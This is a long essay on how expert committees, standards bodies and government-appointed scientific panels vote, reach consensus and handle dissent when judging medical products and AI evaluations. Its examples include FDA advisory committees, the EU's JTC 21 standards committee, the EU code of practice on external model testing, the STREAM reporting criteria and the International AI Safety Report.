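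If three experts are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time.

Suppose two of the experts are replaced with people who are right 55% of the time. The majority is then right if the remaining expert and at least one of the others are right, or if the expert is wrong and both of the others are right. This happens with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.45²) + 0.2 × 0.55², or about 70%. The expert alone is right 80% of the time, so the panel would do better to follow the expert.

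The newcomers know something, but equal votes give their opinions too much weight. The panel's verdict is most accurate when each vote is weighted by the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the member is right. That weight is about 1.39 for the expert and 0.20 for each newcomer, so it would take seven newcomers, all disagreeing with the expert, to outweigh her. A panel of newcomers alone would need about 70 members to match her accuracy by majority vote.

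The accuracy of a majority vote depends on the jurors' independence as well as their skill. Suppose that in half of all cases the three experts rely on the same report, whether right or wrong, and so vote identically. The majority is then right in 80% of those cases and 89.6% of the rest, or 84.8% overall. Jurors who have written papers together, as some of SafeBench's had, probably rely on the same sources fairly often.

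The non-technical members may be the 80% judges on some questions. For example, the former head of a benefits office may be right 80% of the time about how benefits staff use a computer's recommendations, and the engineers 55%. Fixed weights for each group would then be wrong for some questions. A panel also rarely has a record of how often its members were right, so any precise weights would be guesses.

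The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, such as whether a test's questions were in a model's training data. Philosophers disagree about whether there are correct answers to questions such as whether a model's benefits justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident. Even if there are, nobody can check who usually finds them, so there is no accuracy figure, such as 80% or 55%, to put into the formula. The calculation above therefore does not justify leaving political members out of a decision about acceptable risk.

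Fairness is a better argument for majority voting on such decisions. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But the people who would bear the risk did not choose the jurors, so it's not obvious that the jurors' votes are the ones that should count equally. There may also be good reason to treat the two options differently, for instance when only one is irreversible.

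### A change of voting method

FDA committees provide the best evidence on how a voting rule affects real panels. Most members are medical and scientific experts, who sit with representatives of patients, consumers and industry. Members are not chosen as politicians or officials, so the committees are better evidence about voting than about mixing technical and political members.

Until August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in turn, giving their reasons as they voted. Since then they have voted at the same time, usually by pressing a button, and explained their votes afterwards. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) explains that early votes might create "momentum" and influence later voters, perhaps without their noticing. Another worry was that comments made during the vote could change how members understood the question, so that they would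 in effect be answering different questions.

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou compared 1,091 votes from 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after it. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and members, they estimated a smaller fall, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

One explanation is herding, in which people follow earlier votes against their own judgment. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the same change to estimate that about half of panellists were willing to do this. Only about 9% of votes in the old system were herd votes, presumably because the earlier votes often agreed with a member's own view or were too mixed to be persuasive. Temporary members were more prone to herding than regular ones, and an official who joins an AI panel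 for a single case might be similarly prone.

Chan and Markou put more emphasis on the discussion before the vote. A member who will hear everyone's reasons during the vote can wait for them, but one who votes at the same time as the others has to ask beforehand. After the change, the share of questions that speakers addressed to a committee member by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and members' speaking time became more equal. The transcripts also showed a wider spread of meanings, as measured by software that places words with similar meanings close together. The wider spread accounted for 52.5% of the fall in unanimity.

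The rest of the fall was not statistically significant, which Chan and Markou reasonably take as a sign that herding is an incomplete explanation. But the estimate for the rest was imprecise and nearly as large as the effect of discussion, so herding could still have been important. The spread of words is also only an indirect measure of information, since a meeting where people strayed off topic would score well too.

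*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* reports that on one panel for heart devices, members who spoke later were more often in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. This further complicates the herding explanation, because simple herding would put later voters in the majority. However, the study included only meetings with a minority vote, so it left out any meeting in which everybody followed the first few speakers.

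Less unanimity is an improvement only if the verdicts are at least as good. Chan and Markou looked at new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. Companies or the FDA later withdrew 6 of 70 (8.6%) from before the change and 5 of 145 (3.4%) from after it. Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions* quotes Chan as saying, based on these figures, that the new method is "more than twice as effective". But with only 11 withdrawals, the difference could easily be luck (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.18), and Chan and Markou's model of the time until withdrawal showed no significant effect either.

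The evidence from safety warnings is better. Among drugs approved without the FDA's most serious warning, 14 of 43 from the earlier period later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from the later period. The newer drugs had been on sale for less time, but the difference remained significant in a model that allowed for this. The difference did not come from committees becoming stricter, since they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after.

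All the committees changed method at once, so there was no control group. The FDA was also tightening its rules on conflicts of interest around that time. Chan and Markou found similar effects on voting and discussion when they allowed for members' conflicts and looked only at the three years on either side of the change. This makes other explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The case for simultaneous voting on an AI panel is still strong, because it takes almost no effort and there is no sign that it made verdicts worse.

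### What the agency does with the vote

The committees only advise the FDA, which makes the decision. In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) compared votes from 2010–2021 with the FDA's subsequent actions. The actions matched 262 of 298 votes (88%). For new drugs, the pattern depended on how long the researchers waited before counting the FDA's actions.

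| What the FDA did on new drugs | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a vote in favour | 85% | 97% |
| Did not approve after a vote against | 88% | 67% |

After one year, the FDA had departed from favourable and unfavourable advice about equally often. By the later date, it looked much more lenient than its advisers. Drugs approved after a negative vote waited a median of 700 days, by which time there may have been new evidence. Many of these approvals therefore did not overrule the committee on the evidence it had seen, although the FDA usually didn't ask it about the new evidence.

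The same problem affects counts of strict decisions. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes 62 decisions in which the FDA was more restrictive than its committee. Of these, 48 were about new products, but 29 of those products later won approval.

A high rate of agreement does not establish that the committees influence the FDA. Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may persuade the agency or may just predict what it was going to do anyway. The agency could also arrange a committee to favour the answer it wants. In July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence for their benefits and safety. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported the vote as a victory for the health agenda of the politician Robert F. Kennedy Jr. When a vote is close, replacing a few members could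 change the result under any voting rule.

The FDA can also avoid an unwelcome vote by not asking a committee for one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55% of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with only 6% of those it approved in 2021.

Officials seem more likely to follow unanimous advice. In Chan and Markou's data, the FDA followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. The unanimous cases were probably clearer, which would explain part of the difference. But if officials also treat unanimity as a sign of strong evidence, a voting method that produces it artificially will give weak evidence too much influence.

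One exception came in 2021, when the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisers had voted almost unanimously against it. Three of them resigned in protest, and by early 2024 the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug. The vote still made the disagreement public and gave critics something definite to cite.

### What the remedies cost

Several rules can limit these problems, but each creates a problem of its own.

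| Remedy | What it helps to prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vote on each question | A verdict that nobody can explain | The panel may certify a test that most members would reject |
| Minimum scores | A high mark in one area hiding a failure in another | One group can eliminate an entry by marking it down |
| Vetoes | A majority ignoring a fatal flaw | The panel rejects many sound tests |
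| Published reasons | Members agreeing on a verdict for incompatible reasons | Extra work, and reasons that members write for an audience |
| Recorded dissent | False unanimity | Members who disagree may face public pressure |

Minimum scores are most useful for requirements that nothing else can replace. A test that measures the wrong thing is useless however convenient it is, so a minimum for validity makes sense. A minimum for ease of use is harder to defend if a good technician could run the test for a regulator. Minimums also reward tactical marking. In the first example, a political group that really thought X deserved a 5 could eliminate it by giving it a 4, whereas under the equal-weight mean that would lower X's average by only half a point.

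People can easily underestimate how many sound tests a veto would block. Suppose that three members each correctly recognise 80% of sound tests and 80% of unsound ones, and that they judge independently. A majority vote would certify 89.6% of the sound tests and 10.4% of the unsound ones. If any one member could block a certificate, the panel would certify only 0.8% of the unsound tests, but also only 51.2% of the sound ones. A panel of thirteen with the same veto rule would certify just 5.5% of the sound tests. A veto may still be justified if a bad certificate could lead to an irreversible release, but it probably isn't if it would leave regulators with no tests to use.

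A narrower veto would apply only to stated flaws, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data. The other members could overrule it only by answering the objection in writing, and someone would still have to judge whether the answer was good enough.

Published reasons matter because a panel and a regulator can reach the same verdict for different reasons. In July 2026, an FDA committee voted 9–3 that a cell therapy for a heart condition had not shown "substantial evidence" of effectiveness (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA rejected the therapy in November, but accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). A company could answer the committee's criticism with a larger trial. The FDA's accusation also raises doubts about the data the company already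 has, and the 9–3 vote is not evidence that the accusation is true.

Recorded dissent takes less work, since it can be as short as a name and a sentence, and some scientific reports include such notes. The FDA goes further and has every member's vote read out by name. It rejected secret ballots because the public should be able to connect an expert opinion with the expert who holds it. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* describes a risk when members care too much about their own votes. A single vote seldom decides the result in a large committee, so members who want to be seen to have voted correctly may think more about that than about the group's decision. If every other member is equally likely to vote either way, one vote decides the result half the time on a panel of three but only 23% of the time on a panel of thirteen. On an AI panel, an official might find it safest to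 vote against every test, because people will remember a certified test that failed and may never hear about a good one that the panel refused.

A more radical remedy is to stop voting. When Robert Califf was FDA commissioner, he wanted to move away from what he called "gladiator votes" on a single yes-or-no question and put more emphasis on the discussion. Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* argues that a meeting about opioids showed how hard this is. Without a tally, an agency can more easily pick out the comments it likes. Committee members want to keep voting. The Federation of American Scientists interviewed 30 of them, and 26 gave voting the highest rating for importance, though people with a vote have an obvious reason to value it.

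A panel can combine some of these remedies with little extra work. The seven members in the earlier example could vote simultaneously on validity and relevance, and then on whether to certify. The votes would be 5–2, 5–2 and 3–4, and the panel would have to explain the contradiction before issuing anything. The two members who think the test is irrelevant might say which decision they had in mind, and the panel could then certify the test for a narrower use.

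## How do standards committees agree on what a valid AI test is?

Unlike an FDA committee, which judges one drug at a time, a standards committee writes a text that many companies will later apply to their own products. Its members therefore have to agree on a method before they know whose product will pass.

That text can have legal force in Europe. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows an approved standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's request for the standards lists Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which range from risk management to accuracy and cybersecurity.

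Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21.

### From a request to the Official Journal

The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. National governments first vote in a committee on a formal request, which the Commission then sends to the standards organisations. The Commission sent its first request on AI in 2023 and a revised one in 2025.

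Experts in JTC 21 then write drafts. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers. They cannot vote and do not draft, but they explain the law and comment on the text. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found faults in the level of detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together.

The officials also rejected letting companies use an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. The Commission concluded that the two texts defined "risk" too differently. ISO standards usually define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment company could manage risks to its own objectives well and still treat applicants unfairly. JTC 21 could not have overruled the officials, because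 the Commission controls the last step of the process.

When a draft is ready, the national bodies put it out for public comment and vote on it in a 12-week stage called the Enquiry. JTC 21 has to decide what to do about each comment. Usually an eight-week Formal Vote follows, in which members accept or reject a fixed text. They must give reasons for a "no" and cannot attach conditions to a "yes". A country that likes nine of the ten tests in a draft therefore has to accept or reject all ten, and the Enquiry is its main chance to object to the tenth.

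The Commission then assesses the finished standard against a checklist. One item is that the tests should be reproducible and appropriate for showing objectively that a product meets the law. "Reproducible" covers reliability, but only the word "appropriate" covers validity. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

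A member state or the European Parliament can still object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference, so it rules on a challenge to its own earlier decision.

| Stage | Who decides | Technical or political | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission and a committee of governments | Political | Work that would have legal effect |
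| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 | Mostly technical | A draft going to the Enquiry |
| Enquiry and Formal Vote | National standards bodies | Mostly technical, but voting by country | Adoption of the standard |
| Assessment | Commission officials | Officials, some with technical training | The legal effect, though not the standard itself |
| Formal objection | The Commission, after a government or the Parliament objects | Political | Continued legal effect |

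### What counts as consensus?

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus is a weaker standard that requires general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Members must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Whether a committee has reached consensus depends largely on the meaning of "sustained", "substantial" and "important". Suppose a consumer organisation objects for a year that a draft contains no test for bias against disabled people, while everyone else is content. The opposition is certainly sustained, but someone still has to decide whether the issue is substantial and whether one consumer organisation is an important part of the interests concerned.

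Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the committee chair decides. If there is doubt, the national members can settle the matter by majority vote, and the committee must record any sustained opposition. Consumer groups, trade unions and similar partner organisations can have their opposition recorded but have no vote.

At the end of the process, CEN measures consensus by counting votes. A standard passes if 55% of the voting members support it and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. EU governments normally need the same percentages to pass a law in the Council. A CEN standard can therefore count as having consensus even if nearly half the voting members oppose it. CENELEC, which leads on some standards, requires a simple majority and 71% of weighted votes, with weights from 3 for Malta to 29 for Germany.

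When the Commission has requested a standard, CEN counts the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the EU, Norway and Iceland. If the smaller group approves, the standard passes even if the full membership rejects it, so Britain and Türkiye can't block it despite having a quarter of the population that CEN covers. If only the full membership approves, the result is "pending" under CEN's *Voting policy*. The technical committee then discusses the problem, and if CEN's Technical Board still cannot agree, the smaller group makes the final decision by weighted vote.

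Going by the population figures in the rules, no two countries can block a standard on population if all 29 members vote. Germany and France, the two largest, together have only 33.3%. Adding Austria brings them to 35.3%, which is enough. Small countries can also block a standard by number. The 14 smallest have under 10% of the population, but if they all vote against a standard, only 15 of 29 members (52%) remain in favour, too few to adopt it.

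These thresholds protect countries from one another. They do much less to protect a minority that exists in every country, such as disabled job applicants, because each national body has to combine all the views in its country into one vote.

### Who takes part?

In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of JTC 21's participants. According to Euronews (2025), 54 of the 143 participants represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four participants each, Google at least three and Amazon two. Civil society groups made up 9%. Academics made up 16%, according to the campaigners' questions to the European Commission (2025).

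By contrast, the Commission pointed the Ombudsman to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It had no official statistics.

Both claims could be true of the same people. If the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, companies would hold only 38% of the places by the campaigners' own figures, and everyone else 62%. It matters who pays the consultants, but outsiders cannot easily find out. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. FDA committees, by contrast, have each member's vote read out by name.

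Seat counts are also a rough guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund this work, giving ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, though that money covers all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. A large technology company can assign several engineers to AI standards alone.

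### When a technical choice is about values

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that companies are writing the rules for their own products, including rules on fundamental rights. The organisation's companion article, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), notes that earlier standards covered subjects such as machine safety and chemicals in toys. The EU still uses its 2012 standardisation law (European Union, 2012), whose recitals give product sizes and compatibility between products as examples of what standards can cover. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights and fairness.

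An invented example shows why that matters for testing. A recruitment system receives applications from 1,000 men, 500 of them suitable, and 1,000 women, 300 of them suitable. It accepts 80% of suitable people and 10% of unsuitable people in both groups, so it accepts 450 men (45%) and 310 women (31%).

The hiring system passes a test that compares error rates, because they don't differ between the sexes. In a test that compares acceptance rates, women succeed only 69% as often as men, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a warning sign. Both tests are reliable and both calculations are correct, but a committee can't know which test is valid until it decides what fairness in hiring means. Statisticians can show what follows from each definition, but they have no special authority to choose one. If the committee simply puts a formula into the standard, it makes that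 choice for every employer who relies on the presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC stressed openness in a reply that the Commission passed on to the Ombudsman. They said that anyone can comment during the Enquiry, and that the committee has published a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness, which is more than committees usually do. The Commission added that the work needs people with industrial expertise, that companies are the main users of standards, and that officials check the result against the law.

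The last of these replies is the strongest, because the Commission answers to an elected Parliament and has already used its power on the question of what risk means. But its checklist is better for finding conflicts with the Act than for choosing between two definitions of fairness that are both compatible with it. The Enquiry helps less than it seems to, because a member of the public would have to notice that the choice of a formula in a technical draft is also a choice about values.

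The campaigners wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which bar members with conflicts of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against barring members, but it doesn't apply to the campaigners' other request, which was to make experts' affiliations and consultants' clients public. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

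The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, examined the question of secrecy. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished standards that form part of EU law. Anjinho noted in a letter, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), that the court had not decided whether this also applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect and that releasing working papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record kept with the Commission's reply (European Commission, 2026). She still asked for more transparency in her announcement, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of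 EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

### One standard, and a later deadline

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the whole route. JTC 21's draft, *Artificial intelligence* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), went to CEN's members for Enquiry in October 2025. Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its publication in the Official Journal to 14 October.

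EN 18286 covers how a company organises its governance, documentation and control of a system over the system's life. The article of the AI Act behind it requires companies to have procedures for testing, so an auditor can now check that a company tests its systems and keeps records. The auditor could still approve a company that carefully documents a poor test, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) goes too far in saying "This standard changes everything." ANEC, the consumer organisation, took a more positive view in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), saying that the standard turns legal requirements into processes that people can verify and that ANEC's experts had contributed from the beginning.

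In July 2026 CEN and CENELEC still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as forthcoming. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Drawing the group from experts who were already active saves time, but it favours organisations that could afford to take part earlier.

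Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, gives two main reasons for the delays. JTC 21 has an unusually large and varied membership, so consensus takes a long time. The Commission also asked for standards in areas with no established practice. Even a small committee whose members all agreed would face the second problem, because it would have no proven test to adopt.

The delays eventually changed the law. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its recitals list the late standards as one reason, along with national governments' delays in setting up the bodies that will check compliance. JTC 21 had no power over the Act's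 dates, and nobody has shown that any member stalled on purpose. But a committee that fails to agree can hold up a law that two elected institutions have passed, and companies that dislike the law gain from the delay.

The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but might reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered unsatisfactory standards. In the meantime it could issue guidance.

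### Who has to test a frontier model?

The most detailed public argument about AI evaluation in Europe took place outside the standards organisations. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and until harmonised standards for them exist, developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, organised the drafting in 2024 and 2025. (It can also evaluate models itself and receive warnings from a scientific panel.)

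The procedure was very different from JTC 21's. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. The developers had additional workshops with the chairs. The chairs were a mixed group that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Marietje Schaake, the former member of the European Parliament who had co-chaired Stanford's audit contest. Participants did not vote, so the chairs did not need formal consensus.

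One main dispute was whether developers must let outsiders test their most capable models before release. The Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but does not specify who should do it. A recital mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Developers could read this as permission to do all the testing themselves, while their critics could read it as a sign that legislators expected outsiders to take part.

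| Text | What outsiders would do | When a developer could do without them |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Assess risks and safeguards, with testing before release | Where outside assessment was not appropriate |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Assess systemic risk before release, including by evaluating the model | If the model counted as sufficiently safe |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Evaluate the model | If it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable earlier model, or if no qualified evaluator can be found |

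The final Code, from July, is more exact about exceptions than the March draft but gives outsiders a narrower job. The March draft asked them to assess the risk, with model evaluations as one part of that work. The final Code asks them to carry out evaluations, while the developer combines the results with other evidence and judges whether the risk is acceptable. For example, an outsider might find that a model can help novices with a dangerous task, but the developer would decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

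Technology companies and their trade associations pressed for lighter duties. CCIA Europe, whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the external risk assessments in the third draft, saying the Act itself did not require them. Companies also worried about trade secrets and delayed releases. Safety researchers and civil society groups wanted outside testing to stay mandatory, because a developer that tests its own model has a reason to stop looking for problems once the results are good enough to justify a release.

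The chairs did not say who had asked for each change. The exceptions probably owe a lot to the companies, and the general rule probably survived because researchers and civil society defended it. But the chairs may also have wanted the exceptions themselves, because testing every small update from scratch would use up the time of the few organisations able to do it.

The exception for similarly safe models helps with that problem. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if a new model poses no greater risk than an earlier one that has already been through the full process. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores. If the new model has a dangerous ability that the benchmarks don't measure, it will look similar to the old one, and the developer can skip the evaluation that might have revealed the ability.

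To use the other exception, a developer must have looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. If it finds nobody qualified, it must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible because a lack of evidence would otherwise count in the model's favour. But the developer writes the call, and a call that offers little access or money may attract no qualified applicants. To make outside evaluations more credible, developers must also give evaluators enough access, information and time, and may not store and analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

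The Code also comes closer than EN 18286 to describing a valid test. It requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is not an artefact of a faulty method), external validity and reproducibility. These are the right properties, but evaluators must work out for themselves how to demonstrate them for a particular model.

Companies could not vote against the Code, but they could refuse to sign it. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rule on outside evaluators, so that rule cannot have been its main objection. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do.

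### STREAM and the easier question

Agreement was quicker on the more modest question of what a developer should tell readers about a test it has already run. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies usually publish such results in a "model report" released with a new model.

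| Group | Criteria | Example of what a report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would suggest that a dangerous ability is present or absent |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | How the graders worked and how far they agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | The number of runs and the uncertainty in the score |
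| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, and who they were |
| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would prove the conclusion wrong |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. The three criteria for automated grading do not apply to a test graded by people, and the two for tests without a human baseline do not apply to a test that has one, so 23 criteria apply to a test with both human grading and a human baseline.

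A scorer gives each criterion one point, half a point or none. For the first example in the table, a report earns half a point if it states whether a score on the test could be strong evidence either way. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges, justify them, and disclose whether the evaluators set them before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert skill, since answering the questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more tests. A reader who saw only the score would not know that such an easy test can rule out an ability but not confirm it.

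Three lead authors separately expanded an earlier checklist, then merged their versions. They revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two real model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response to their comments. The authors made the final decisions, with no vote or national veto.

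The companies that STREAM would grade still had some influence on it. STREAM was meant to avoid much extra work for companies' safety teams, and criteria that experts flagged as potentially sensitive were changed or removed. A developer can leave hazardous details out of its report without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement about them. This is a reasonable compromise for weapons research if the body has the time and skill to check what it receives.

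STREAM makes agreement easier by not assessing whether a test is any good. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report could meet the standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed, and they warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. People with different interests can agree fairly easily on whether a report gives the number of test questions, but they would find it harder to agree on whether those questions represent the real danger. A report that meets the standard only gives them the information to argue about it. The standard is also voluntary. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria to three frontier model reports from spring 2025, which the companies had written before the standard existed.

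A company earns the point for STREAM's last criterion only if the report that publishes the score also describes any notable disagreements over what the results mean. JTC 21's rules also require a record of sustained opposition, but the committee's working documents are closed to the public.

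## How do scientific panels chosen by governments handle disagreement?

Governments set up scientific panels to tell them what the evidence shows, but experts on AI often disagree about that. How much of the disagreement readers see depends on who appoints the members, who writes the report and who may change its wording. Three such panels now deal with AI. They are usually compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988; the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes this comparison for the UN's panel.

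| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who writes | Who may change the text | What happens to dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The chair picks writers; governments nominate advisers | The writers | The chair and the writers | Advisers may have it noted in a footnote or appendix |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 people; the General Assembly votes | The members | The members | One disclaimer covers the whole report |
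| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The members | The members | Depends on the panel's voting rules |
| IPCC | Governments nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them | The authors | Governments, for the summary, if the authors agree | Delegates negotiate until nobody objects |

### A chair with the last word

The International AI Safety Report dates from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, where governments agreed to commission a shared assessment of advanced AI. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Each country at the summit and the UN could nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, picked the writers and made the final decisions on scope and wording.

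If the nominees disagreed about a draft, the chair and the secretariat first looked for a text that all the nominees could accept. If that failed, the chair decided, so a government's nominee could not remove a finding from the report. The nominees then saw a near-final version, and anyone who still disagreed could have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) keeps this basic arrangement. The nominees gave "technical feedback only", and the writers, led by the chair, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Formally, this gives the writers more authority than the 2024 rules did, which would matter if they and the chair disagreed about a sentence.

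All the nominees are political members, because governments or international organisations chose them, but some are also leading scientists. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed 31 members as of July 2025. At least 18 worked for governments or international organisations, including a Turkish official responsible for foreign relations and a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. Others were professors of computer science, and one was the chief technology officer of Sony.

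The 2026 edition does not name the United States among the countries that nominated advisers. A nominee who disagrees can ask for a footnote, but there is no record of why a government did not nominate anyone.

Giving one person the final decision prevents deadlock, but the report may then follow that person's opinions. Bengio has publicly warned for years that people could lose control of AI, and the 2024 rules did not require him to publish the nominees' comments or explain why he rejected any. His choice of writers gives some protection against a one-sided report. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who took different sides in the argument about evidence-based AI policy, both worked on the 2026 edition. Reviewers from civil society groups and from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also commented on a draft.

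### "Could not rule out"

Experts disagree about how much AI models help untrained people make biological weapons. In their summary of recent developments, Bengio and colleagues write that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because the companies' tests "could not rule out" that the models would give novices real help with such weapons.

Both sides can accept that sentence because, like the invented trial's 15-point result, it can be read to mean either that nobody has shown an effect or that nobody has ruled out a large one. The sentence is also mostly about what the companies did, which is easier to verify than what their models can do.

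The wording fits very different results. It would be true of a trial with five people in each group that found no difference, because a trial that small can rule out almost nothing. That result should hardly change anyone's mind. The wording would also be true of a trial with 170 people in each group that found the full 15 points, with an interval of about 4.5 to 25.5, which is fairly strong evidence that the model helps. A minister who read only the summary could not tell which trial the companies' tests more closely resembled.

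Bengio argued for this kind of caution at a discussion covered by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. He said researchers should avoid claims that might turn out to be wrong, above all when governments could act on them. But a writer who follows that rule strictly will prefer weak claims, since they are the hardest to refute. Stating how large an effect the tests could have detected would be just as safe and would give the minister more information.

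The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists AI's biological risks among the areas where the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but that the actual extent of the risk is poorly understood. The panel therefore takes a position on the direction of the effect but not its size, whereas the wording "could not rule out" takes no position on either.

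### Forty names and one vote

The UN panel's founding resolution passed by consensus in August 2025, but choosing the members was more contentious. An open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*, and the Secretary-General proposed 40 people, with no more than two of any nationality. An early draft of the resolution had included an independent appointment committee. A later draft replaced it with a closed list from the Secretary-General, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, so the General Assembly could only accept or reject all 40 together.

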